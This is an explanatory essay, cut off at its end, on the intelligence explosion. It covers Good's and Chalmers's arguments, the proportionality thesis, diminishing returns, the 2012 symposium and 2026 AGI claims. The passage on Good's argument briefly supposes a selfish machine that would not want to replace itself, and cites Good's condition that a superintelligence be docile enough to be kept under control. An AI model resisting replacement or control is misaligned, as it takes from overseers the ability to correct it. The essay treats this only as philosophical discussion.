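# The intelligence explosion: the argument, the evidence that it is near, and what rapid deployment of general AI would require

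## The idea, its history and its vocabulary

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which each generation of intelligent machines builds a more intelligent one, so that machine intelligence rises rapidly to far above the human level. Many writers call it "the singularity". The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the idea its standard form in the 1960s. For decades afterwards it was discussed mostly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums. It is now relevant to what AI companies do. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes the major laboratories as investing heavily in systems that refine themselves.

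### Good's argument

An early version of the idea appears in Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, but going from that to "the baby Newton" would add only a small percentage to the cost. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that point Good expected "explosive" development in science. He explained in a note that he meant development far faster than in any science before.

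Three years later, Good (1965) reduced the argument to its core in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

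In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers filled in the reasoning between the last two steps. Suppose people build a machine, M1, that is more intelligent than any of them and therefore better at designing machines. M1 can design a machine, M2, that is more intelligent than any machine people can design. Because people designed M1, M2 is also more intelligent than M1. The same reasoning then applies to M2.

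This argument shows less than the word "explosion" suggests. It concludes that each machine in a series could build a better successor, but leaves open how much better each successor would be and how long it would take to build. Intelligence scores of 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on rise at every step but never reach 2. The argument also works only if each machine does what it is capable of doing, a condition Chalmers states openly. Good had already noticed in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none.

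Good's best-known line is that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make. Shortened versions often drop his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted the condition in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but thought Good had not taken it seriously enough. Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

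### What people have meant by "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops behaving normally, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. The word entered discussions of technology through an obituary, Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation between the two mathematicians about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase and doesn't mention machine intelligence. Von Neumann had an idea much closer to Good's in his work on machines that build other machines. In passages that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, he proposed that machines below some critical size can make only simpler ones, but that above it the process "can become explosive", with each machine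 producing others more capable than itself. Ulam's sentence doesn't connect this idea to the singularity.

The entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints Vernor Vinge's short piece for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, along with a later interview in which he dated his first use of "technological singularity" to a panel discussion in 1982. In *Omni* he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Part of his evidence was that science-fiction writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. In the interview he said that he and von Neumann both expected a future nobody could foresee, but that for him the cause was the creation of something smarter than a human. In 1993 he listed four ways this could happen,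 including networks of computers together with their users, and biological improvement of the human brain.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the word "singularity" its widest audience and a different emphasis. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In his account, exponential growth across technology as a whole drives this change, and people eventually merge with their machines. Kurzweil added that growth rates would remain mathematically finite, however extreme they looked.

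Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted the ideas that share this name into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good and Yudkowsky himself). The three support one another in their modest forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. Someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict the year 2099 assumes that the world after smarter-than-human AI is predictable, which the strong event-horizon view denies. The same forecaster also assumes that chips will keep improving at the old pace even after machines far quicker than people are designing them.

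Chalmers distinguished three senses of "singularity", which do not correspond to Yudkowsky's schools. In the loose sense, a singularity is any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. The core sense falls between these and refers to an intelligence explosion through the process Good described, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Chalmers kept to the core sense, and most careful discussion since has been about that process, though the labels vary. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) uses "singularity" for an infinite change in finite time and "intelligence explosion" for something milder. Zhang and colleagues call the process an explosion and its end state a singularity.

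Chalmers also defined three levels of machine intelligence. The first, which he called "AI", is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. Because "AI" now also refers to chatbots and spam filters, "general AI" is a clearer name for this level, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as an ordinary person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Good's ultraintelligent machine falls somewhere in the upper part of this scale, and Chalmers's argument proceeds from each level to the next.

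### Smarter, faster or more numerous

Machines could outpace human researchers by thinking better, thinking faster, or being more numerous, and each possibility has its own version of the intelligence explosion.

The argument for a speed explosion starts from the observation that computers double in speed at regular intervals, say every two years. Suppose the engineers who achieve those doublings are programs running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years. The engineers now work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the process well before that, as Chalmers acknowledged, but he saw little reason to think human brains run anywhere near those limits.

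A population explosion is rapid growth in the number of artificial researchers. Ray Solomonoff (1985) explained in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* why this might be easy. Training the first intelligent machine would be very expensive, but the next would cost little to train because the contents of one machine's memory can be transferred to another. He imagined ten thousand copies, enough to match the computer scientists of his day, and calculated how fast computing might then improve.

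A mind can run faster without becoming more intelligent. Hutter considered a simulated society whose members and surroundings all speed up at the same rate. The members would be no wiser, and the only change they would notice is that the outside world appeared to slow down. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would produce human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. The distinction between speed and intelligence is not sharp, though, because many AI algorithms give better answers when they have more computing power. As Hutter pointed out, extra speed can therefore lead to better decisions.

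The number of minds can also grow without intelligence growing, since a million copies of a mediocre researcher would all be mediocre. Hutter granted that ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but he saw no clear link between the number of people involved in a decision and its quality. Solomonoff was more hopeful about machines. He expected a machine *n* times as large to be much more than *n* times as productive, because its parts could have rapid access to one another "in all conceivable detail", whereas human colleagues share ideas through the narrow channel of speech.

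In principle, intelligence could grow alone, with each generation finding better ways of thinking and running them at the old speed on a single machine. Good hoped that there would eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations. But Hutter doubted that an intelligence explosion was plausible with a fixed stock of computing power, even allowing for better algorithms. Whether he was right has since become one of the main points of dispute, because algorithms can improve much faster than factories can produce chips.

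### How a present-day model is made and measured

The early authors wrote about "designing a machine" without knowing what the work would involve. In rough outline, developers build the most capable current systems by training large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a very long series of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights. In the first stage, the developer feeds the network an enormous quantity of text and has it predict, at each point, the next word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure shifts the weights slightly to make the correct continuations more probable. Over trillions of words, the network picks up grammar, facts and much of the reasoning that people have put into writing.

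To make this raw predictor useful, developers train it further on examples of good answers. They also set it tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems or programs that must pass a test, and reinforce whatever led to success. Good suggested a similar approach in 1962, which was to build partly random networks and train them like a baby, by demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement.

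Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, so improving AI mostly means improving the process that produces them: the network's structure, the data, the practice tasks and the learning procedure. Recursive self-improvement here means that AI contributes to making better AI, which then contributes more. People may still do much of the work. The changes also don't have to involve the weights. Zhang and colleagues sort existing self-improving systems by the layer each one changes, and several change only the model's instructions, its stored notes and skills, or the ordinary software around it.

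All of this needs computing power, or "compute", which has three uses. Training compute is used to produce the final model. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas, usually on smaller models, before a company tries them in an expensive training run. Inference compute is used to run the finished model. With more inference compute, a company can run more copies at once or let each copy work longer on a problem, so a rapid increase in the number of AIs doing research would require inference compute. A chip being used for one of these purposes can't be used for the others at the same time.

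Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level of capability. If last year's algorithms needed 1,000 units of compute to reach some test score and this year's need 250, efficiency has doubled twice. A developer can now train an equally capable model with 250 units, or use all 1,000 to train a better one.

A model by itself only produces output, usually text. An agent is a model running in a loop with software tools. The model chooses an action, such as searching for a document, editing a file or running a program. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next one. Research consists largely of long chains of such actions, so agents matter more to an intelligence explosion than chatbots do.

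Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark stops being informative once the best models score near the maximum, and it favours work that is easy to grade. Time horizons are an attempt to measure a wider range of ability. Researchers time skilled people on tasks that range from minutes to many hours, give the same tasks to a model, and fit a curve to its success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. If that horizon is eight hours, the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. Its horizon at 80 per cent reliability will be shorter. Horizons also depend on the kind of task, so a model with a long horizon in programming may have a much shorter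 one elsewhere.

### Developing general AI and deploying it

None of these measures shows how much of the world's work AI is doing. Developing general AI means building a system, somewhere, that has the necessary abilities. Deploying it means putting that system to work in hospitals, law firms, factories and government offices, where it has to work with existing equipment, rules and habits. The two affect each other, since revenue from customers helps pay for the next generation of chips, but they can proceed at very different speeds.

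In 1985, Solomonoff asked readers to imagine relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year. He thought an expanded community of artificial scientists might produce change on that scale. He contrasted this with how slowly societies had usually absorbed new technology, and often badly even then, giving nuclear energy as an example. An intelligence explosion might therefore advance far inside a few companies' data centres while most workplaces changed little.

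Machine intelligence could also have large effects without an explosion. Good considered a case in which it hit a ceiling and no explosion followed. People would have machines that could search enormous stores of information, translate languages and write uninspired music and poetry at great speed. He thought such machines would still "almost certainly transform both scientific research and trading methods".

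## Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Good's reasoning begins with a machine that already surpasses every human being. Chalmers wanted an argument that begins earlier, before any such machine exists. He divided it into steps so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. With "general AI" in place of his plain "AI", it runs:

1. Absent defeaters, general AI will exist before long.
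2. Once general AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

The first three lines are the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. Their time limits are looser than they sound. "Before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and "before too long" means within one "before long" plus two "soon afters". Chalmers deliberately claimed less than most advocates of the singularity, who were predicting it within decades. In 2010 he thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

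A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. The definition has to be this narrow because, if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence, the conclusion would only be that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

Chalmers treats intelligence as a single quantity that all systems have to some degree, though he also gives a version of the argument without this assumption. He does not count extra speed alone as extra intelligence. In the rest of the paper, he discusses what values AI systems should have and whether a person could survive being uploaded to a computer.

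### The equivalence premise: there will be general AI

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with the emulation argument. The human brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws. Before long, people will be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Such an emulation would be general AI. Chalmers bases the first step on biology, since every organ of the body appears to be a machine in this sense. He bases the second on the claim that people can simulate microphysical processes as closely as they like.

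Critics had attacked each of these steps long before 2010. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 from Gödel's theorem, which implies that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Lucas thought human mathematicians could recognise such truths and were therefore more than machines. The physicist Roger Penrose held that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that the brain does not work by applying rules to symbols.

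Chalmers thinks these objections fail, but for this argument he mostly avoids them. The premise doesn't require general AI to be a conventional computer program, or even a computer. Penrose allows that the brain is a physical mechanism, so engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same quantum processes. Dreyfus's objection doesn't rule out systems that work below the level of explicit rules, such as artificial neural networks.

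John Searle and Ned Block raised a different doubt, that a system could reproduce everything a person does and still lack a mind. In Searle's best-known example, someone answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions for matching symbols, without understanding any Chinese. Chalmers responds by stipulating that, for the purposes of the argument, intelligence is a matter of behaviour alone, meaning a system's physical outputs and its dispositions to produce them. A machine with no inner life could still design better machines, and the effect on the world would be much the same. Under this definition, however, the conclusion does not imply that a superintelligence would understand or experience anything.

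One can still hold that something non-physical steers the brain and that no machine could copy it. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this strong form. He does not rule it out because so little is known about the brain.

Others accept that emulation is possible but doubt that it can happen in time. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the paper in 2012. In one, the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate before long. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers allowed until the end of this century to simulate individual cells and their connections well, a second century for whatever other structure matters inside neurons and across the brain, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates", and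 they fit the first premise only because it allows centuries.

His other argument for the premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found a gap in this reasoning. Intelligent beings would find that evolution had produced them whether human-level intelligence evolved on almost every planet with life or on only one in 10^1000. How much we can infer from human existence about the difficulty of building such intelligence therefore depends on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence.

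Abilities that evolved more than once are better evidence. Octopuses, for example, evolved intelligence in a lineage separate from ours. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the evolutionary record rules out many particular ways in which intelligence might be extremely hard to evolve, but not the general possibility.

Shulman and Bostrom also estimated the computing power needed to rerun evolution. Simulating a billion years of it in one year, with about 10^25 neurons (a generous figure for all the animals alive at one time), would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the day managed 10^16, and another century of Moore's law would not have closed the gap. An engineer could avoid much of natural selection's waste, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, but they could not say whether this would reduce the computation by five orders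 of magnitude or twenty-five. Chalmers accepted that such doubts had weakened the evolutionary argument and made it secondary to emulation.

### The extension premise: from general AI to AI+

An extendible method is one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. The extension premise then amounts to the claim that general AI will come from an extendible method, or from another method that soon leads to one.

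Some ways of making an intelligent being don't qualify. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence every day, but getting better at reproducing does not give parents more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because making an emulation more accurate only makes it a closer copy of the same mind. It could still help if people ran emulated researchers on very fast hardware, modified them, or studied them to learn how thinking works. Brain emulation therefore supports the second premise only indirectly, although it is the route to general AI that best supports the first.

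Machine learning fits the second premise better. If a learning algorithm produces a system at the human level, developers can improve the algorithm or let it learn for longer. Chalmers said much the same of artificial evolution and of programs written by hand, though he doubted that anyone would reach human level by writing the program directly. He also considered enhancing human brains with drugs, surgery or implants, but expected this to be a first stage at best, because biological tissue is slow and the brain's architecture may also impose limits.

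Someone could resist the premise by claiming that humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be, or that people's ability to create intelligence happens to stop exactly at their own level. Chalmers finds neither claim very plausible. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to the claim of extendibility. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, the guest editor's survey of the commentaries, reports that McDermott saw no guarantee of steady progress even in hardware, where breakthroughs are discontinuous and unpredictable. McDermott added that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that the second premise needs only a method that extends from the human level to somewhat beyond it, and that later systems can find new methods of their own.

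### What AI in late 2026 shows about these two premises

Developers built the leading systems of late 2026 with machine learning, without emulating a brain or rerunning evolution. People still disagree about whether these systems already count as general AI.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment in *Nature*, that by reasonable standards there are now "artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Part of the background is Alan Turing's imitation game, which tests whether a machine can pass as human in written conversation. According to Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, judges in March 2025 took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time.

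Company leaders have since gone further, saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI, the industry's usual name for general AI) is already here. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that the term's meaning has shifted since it appeared only in technical papers.

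AGI Society compares Astra with tests that researchers had proposed, including ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. The system has to work out the goal and the rules by acting. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard test software. With software that preserved its reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9 per cent and used fewer actions than the median human in the comparison. Most of the apparent shortfall in intelligence on this test therefore came from the model losing its earlier reasoning between requests, which the change in software fixed.

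The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that benchmarks test specific capabilities under controlled conditions, so high scores do not entail general intelligence. In March 2025, eighteen months before Astra, a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence found that 76 per cent of leading researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

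Part of this disagreement is about how high to set the standard. Chalmers set it fairly low, at the average human, judged by behaviour, and allowed centuries for reaching it. On those terms, the equivalence premise no longer looks like the weak point of his argument. Critics can still reasonably ask for evidence of breadth, since even a demanding benchmark tests only a small part of intellectual work.

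The extension premise depends more on the method than on any single score. Machine learning has so far been extendible in the way Chalmers expected, since developers have built more capable systems by training for longer and improving the algorithms. The later training on tasks with checkable answers also removes one reason to expect a ceiling at the human level. A network that only learns to predict human writing might level off near the best human writing, but this later training rewards a program that passes its tests even if no human could have written it. This doesn't show that AI+ exists, because AI+ has to be more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and the ARC-AGI-3 comparison is with the median.

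The line between general AI and AI+ may also be less clear than the argument suggests. In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom noted that software was already superhuman in many fields, and they thought AI was unlikely to perform at a uniformly human level, except perhaps through brain emulation. A system can surpass every human at some kinds of work while failing at others that most people manage. By the time it can do the remaining work and qualifies as general AI, it may already be AI+ in most respects.

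### The amplification premise: from AI+ to AI++

The third premise is Good's argument in a stricter form. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator, who may be human, AI₀. The difference in intelligence between them is δ (delta), and one system is "significantly" more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. For each later step, AIₙ₊₁ is a system that AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. The argument then has three steps:

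1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. Whenever there is an AIₙ, there will be an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters.
3. If the series continues without end, there will be AI++.

The first step is true by definition, and the argument depends almost entirely on the second. The second step repeats the reasoning about M1 and M2, but each machine must now exceed its predecessor by at least δ. This requires an increase in intelligence to bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and identifies it as the argument's most crucial assumption. If it holds, AI₁ can create a system that exceeds anything AI₀ could create, including AI₁ itself, by at least δ, and each later system can do the same.

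The third step also needs some care, because even an endless series of increases might never add up to the gap between a human and a superintelligence. Chalmers avoids this problem by treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence (his example is a hundredfold increase).

If human intelligence is 1, the best machine people can build has an intelligence of 1.1, and the thesis holds exactly, then that machine can build one with an intelligence of 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. The next reaches 1.331, and the *n*th reaches 1.1ⁿ. The 49th machine, at about 107, is the first to exceed 100 times human intelligence. Reaching that level would take 463 generations with gains of 1 per cent each time, and seven with a doubling each time.

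The argument so far does not specify how long a generation lasts. To conclude that AI++ follows "soon after" AI+, Chalmers also assumes that AI+ systems run on hardware much faster than the brain. If "soon after" means thirty years, 49 generations have to average a little over seven months each.

The result is very different if the gains shrink. Chalmers gives the example of a 10 per cent increase that leads to only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … approaches about 1.21, so the machines never get more than about 21 per cent beyond their human designers, and 18 of those 21 points come in the first three generations. The table compares this case with constant gains and with gains that shrink more slowly.

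| Gain per generation | After 3 generations | After 10 | After 49 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 1.33 | 2.59 | 107 | No limit |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … (10% divided by the generation's number) | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.55 | No limit |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … (halving) | 1.18 | 1.21 | 1.21 | About 1.21 |

In the middle row, intelligence grows without limit, but a hundredfold increase would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations. So proving that machines can always build better machines, without limit, would not establish the third premise.

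Gains can roughly halve at each step if design ability rises only with the square root of intelligence. A designer four times as intelligent as a person could then build a machine only twice as intelligent as the best one people can build. Suppose people build a machine 1.1 times as intelligent as themselves. That machine builds one of 1.1 × √1.1, or about 1.15, the next reaches 1.18, and later machines approach 1.21 without exceeding it. The process stalls even though each machine is a better designer than the one before it, as Good said.

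The square-root rule is plausible. It follows if doubling the target's intelligence makes the design task four times as hard, while a designer's capacity for work grows only in proportion to its intelligence. Gwern quotes someone who tried several assumptions about difficulty in a spreadsheet, including this fourfold one, and concluded that almost any non-linear rise in difficulty prevents a runaway. The spreadsheet left out any benefit from hardware that keeps improving for other reasons.

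### Why proportionality might hold, and for what measure

Chalmers supports the thesis only briefly. He suggests that a 10 per cent increase in intelligence-related abilities would probably lead to all sorts of intellectual breakthroughs, and so to an increase of more than 10 per cent in the next generation. His example is Alan Turing. He says the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. As Thorstad objects in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, this is a single case from the earliest days of computing.

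Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for some class of systems whose members can build further members of the class, and only for a limited number of generations. With gains of 10 per cent per generation, the argument would still hold if proportionality failed at the fiftieth generation.

Whether the thesis is true also depends on how intelligence is measured. If intelligence grows by 10 per cent at each step on one measure, it rises by equal amounts on the logarithm of that measure, so each step is a smaller percentage increase than the last. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which the argument succeeds, there will almost certainly be another on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit people's ordinary sense of what counts as much more intelligent.

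Rescaling can also make steady progress look like an explosion. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence *I* rises steadily towards 1, the level of perfect play. If its intelligence is measured instead as 1/(1 − *I*), the value goes to infinity as the program approaches perfect play, though its chess improves only slightly in the final stretch. Hutter prefers the original scale.

### Limits, takeoff and local peaks

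Chalmers uses "structural obstacles" to mean ways the proportionality thesis, or something like it, could be false. He thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle. He also considers an upper limit on intelligence, a failure to take off, and a process that gets stuck.

Chalmers grants that physics and the theory of computation may cap intelligence somewhere, but he sees little reason to think that humans are close to the cap, since it would be surprising if evolution had reached it so recently. He later debated the subject with Dennett in *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, and said there that the hundred billion or so humans who have ever lived occupy "just the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds.

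A large space of possible minds doesn't guarantee much room for greater intelligence. Hutter illustrates this with games. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, perfect play would be easy to learn, and nothing could be more intelligent than a perfect player. Perfect play also exists in chess, but no feasible computer could work it out, so players could keep getting closer to it without reaching it.

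The real world is far richer than either game, but one formal definition of intelligence implies a limit there too. Under this definition, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and every system has a score between zero and one. AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run, has the highest score. Hutter accepts that this limit might rule out an explosion, but he adds that a tiny lead could still decide which of the systems close to it wins, as it does in sport. He also allows that humans may already be nearly optimal at achieving their goals, though he doubts it.

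Takeoff would fail if higher levels of intelligence exist but people can't build anything above their own. Chalmers replies that the case for the first two premises already counts against this, at least for abilities such as programming. Critics have asked why the human level should be a threshold at all. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists this among the objections of the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable. Chalmers accepts that a system well below the human level could start the same process if it could improve itself, but he thinks humans are the clearest case of a system that can.

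Small improvements to a mind might also lead to a local peak, a design that every small change makes worse even though much better designs exist. Someone who climbs a hill in fog by always stepping upwards will similarly stop at the first summit, even if there is a much higher one across the valley. Chalmers thinks this less likely because minds can vary in an enormous number of ways, and a peak has to be better than its neighbours in all of them at once. He adds that an intelligent designer, unlike natural selection, can "leap" to a promising design some distance away by building it directly.

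If diminishing returns do set in, Chalmers argues that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. His 2012 reply gives the example of a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. If it worked as a team of similar size, its members would have to think roughly 160 million times faster than people. He suggests that such a being is perhaps as far above humans as humans are above dogs. But he had said at the outset that speed alone does not count as intelligence, so he is defending the argument's practical importance and giving up its literal conclusion.

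### The 2012 symposium

By Chalmers's own count, about four of the 26 commentaries were wholeheartedly in favour of a singularity, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected the idea. Of those who rejected it, only McDermott, Plotnitsky and the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord addressed the premises in detail. Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the enthusiasts, wrote that his "Gödel machines", a design for programs that rewrite themselves, were well on the way to an intelligence explosion, but Chalmers noted that their implementation lagged far behind the theory.

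McDermott objected to the amplification premise. A series of improvements, each exponentially smaller than the last, approaches a limit, so a series of better and better machines need not lead to superintelligence. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, because each system has to beat its predecessor by at least δ. That is correct, but it doesn't show that machines able to meet this standard will exist. If the proportionality thesis is false, the improvements will shrink as McDermott described. Chalmers acknowledged that one could question the premise itself. He also defended it by appealing to the vastness of the space of possible designs and the chance that smarter systems will find new methods.

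Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue that ordinary AI could never lead to AI++. Ordinary computers belong to a class of machines he labelled M2. Machines in a higher class, M3, could compute things that no ordinary computer can, but an M2 machine cannot create one. Chalmers replied that intelligence in the everyday sense varies enormously within a single class. If human brains are in M2, then so are mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think Einstein was near the limit of intelligence for that class. And if nature contains processes that no computer can reproduce, a computer that controlled physical equipment might use them to build an M3 machine.

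Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, thought that designing a mind greater than the human one would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers replied that emulation, artificial evolution and machine learning could all succeed without such a theory. The systems of 2026 support his reply, since engineers train neural networks without first having a full account of how people think. According to Awret, Aleksander also suggested that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability, which directly challenges the proportionality thesis. Yet Chalmers, in his reply, expressed "mild disappointment" that no commentator had focused on that thesis or on the structure of the space of possible minds, since he thought his argument might depend largely on them.

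Other critics objected to the argument's focus on intelligence. Susan Greenfield, Francis Heylighen and Chris Nunn stressed understanding, embodiment and culture, which they feared AI would lack. Chalmers replied that the steps still follow if "understanding" replaces "intelligence" throughout, and that engineers can give an AI a body and a society of other intelligent systems. Daniel Dennett objected that human concerns will distort any measure of intelligence people devise. Chalmers answered that a conclusion based on such a measure would at least be about something people care about.

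The economist Robin Hanson had the opposite complaint, that the conclusion was too weak to matter. Average scores on intelligence tests had been rising by about three points per decade, a trend called the Flynn effect. Hanson argued that, given time, this trend and the development of culture would produce superintelligence without machines designing machines. Chalmers replied that the issue was how long this would take. At three points per decade, scores would rise 90 points in three centuries, which might bring people to the level of AI+ but not AI++.

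One of the responses Chalmers found most interesting came from outside the symposium, when a teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley observed that Good's reasoning seemed to apply equally well to teaching. A superteacher is someone whom people have taught to surpass every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Teaching teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion.

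Nobody expects one, so something in the reasoning must fail, and Chalmers considered what that might be. People may be unable to produce a superteacher at all. A teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the fixed capacity of the human brain may bring diminishing returns. AI developers can make the network larger, change how it learns and give it more computing power, so fixed capacity limits them much less than it limits teachers. Whether their improvements would then be proportionate is still an open question.

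## Which abilities would grow

The proportionality thesis is about amounts of intelligence, so it requires a single scale on which a mouse, a person and a machine can all be placed. Many philosophers and psychologists doubt that such a scale exists. If they are right, the claim that intelligence will explode has no definite meaning until someone specifies which abilities would grow.

### Doubts about a single scale

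The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present an early version of the argument in a talk. He complained that Chalmers never properly defined AI, AI+ or AI++ and, when questioned, resorted to an unspecified quantity called "G". *The Singularity, Again*, a blog post on the debate, criticises Pigliucci for a poor grasp of the argument. The published paper defines all three levels, but each definition relies on the word "intelligence", so the complaint still partly applies.

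People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is some evidence for a common scale of ability. Psychologists call the shared factor *g*, or general intelligence, though Chalmers notes that some researchers consider it a statistical artefact. Even if *g* is real, the correlations behind it come from humans, who have similar brains and upbringings, so a trained network might still prove theorems brilliantly but plan badly. *The Singularity, Again* also reports Ned Block's suggestion that human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks" that won't explode.

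### A capacity that amplifies itself

Chalmers answers by restating the argument without intelligence, using two capacities, G (unrelated to psychologists' *g*) and H. G is self-amplifying, which means that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have G. H is any capacity people care about. The argument also assumes that people can create a system with more G than they have, and that a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H. If these assumptions hold and nothing intervenes to stop the process, G explodes and H rises with it. The argument can therefore work even if intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, provided that one of them is self-amplifying.

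In his example, G is programming ability and H is some specific reasoning ability. Programming ability then compounds as intelligence did in the original argument. If people have a programming ability of 1 and each generation of machines is 20 per cent better than the last, starting from the human level, the 26th machine is the first to pass 100.

How much reasoning improves as programming improves depends on how the two are linked. Chalmers requires only a loose link, in which, for any level of H, some level of G guarantees it. The table shows four illustrative links. Each assumes the same growth in G and sets the human level at 1 on both scales.

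| How reasoning (H) depends on programming (G) | H when G is 100 | Generations until H reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|
| H = G | 100 | 26 |
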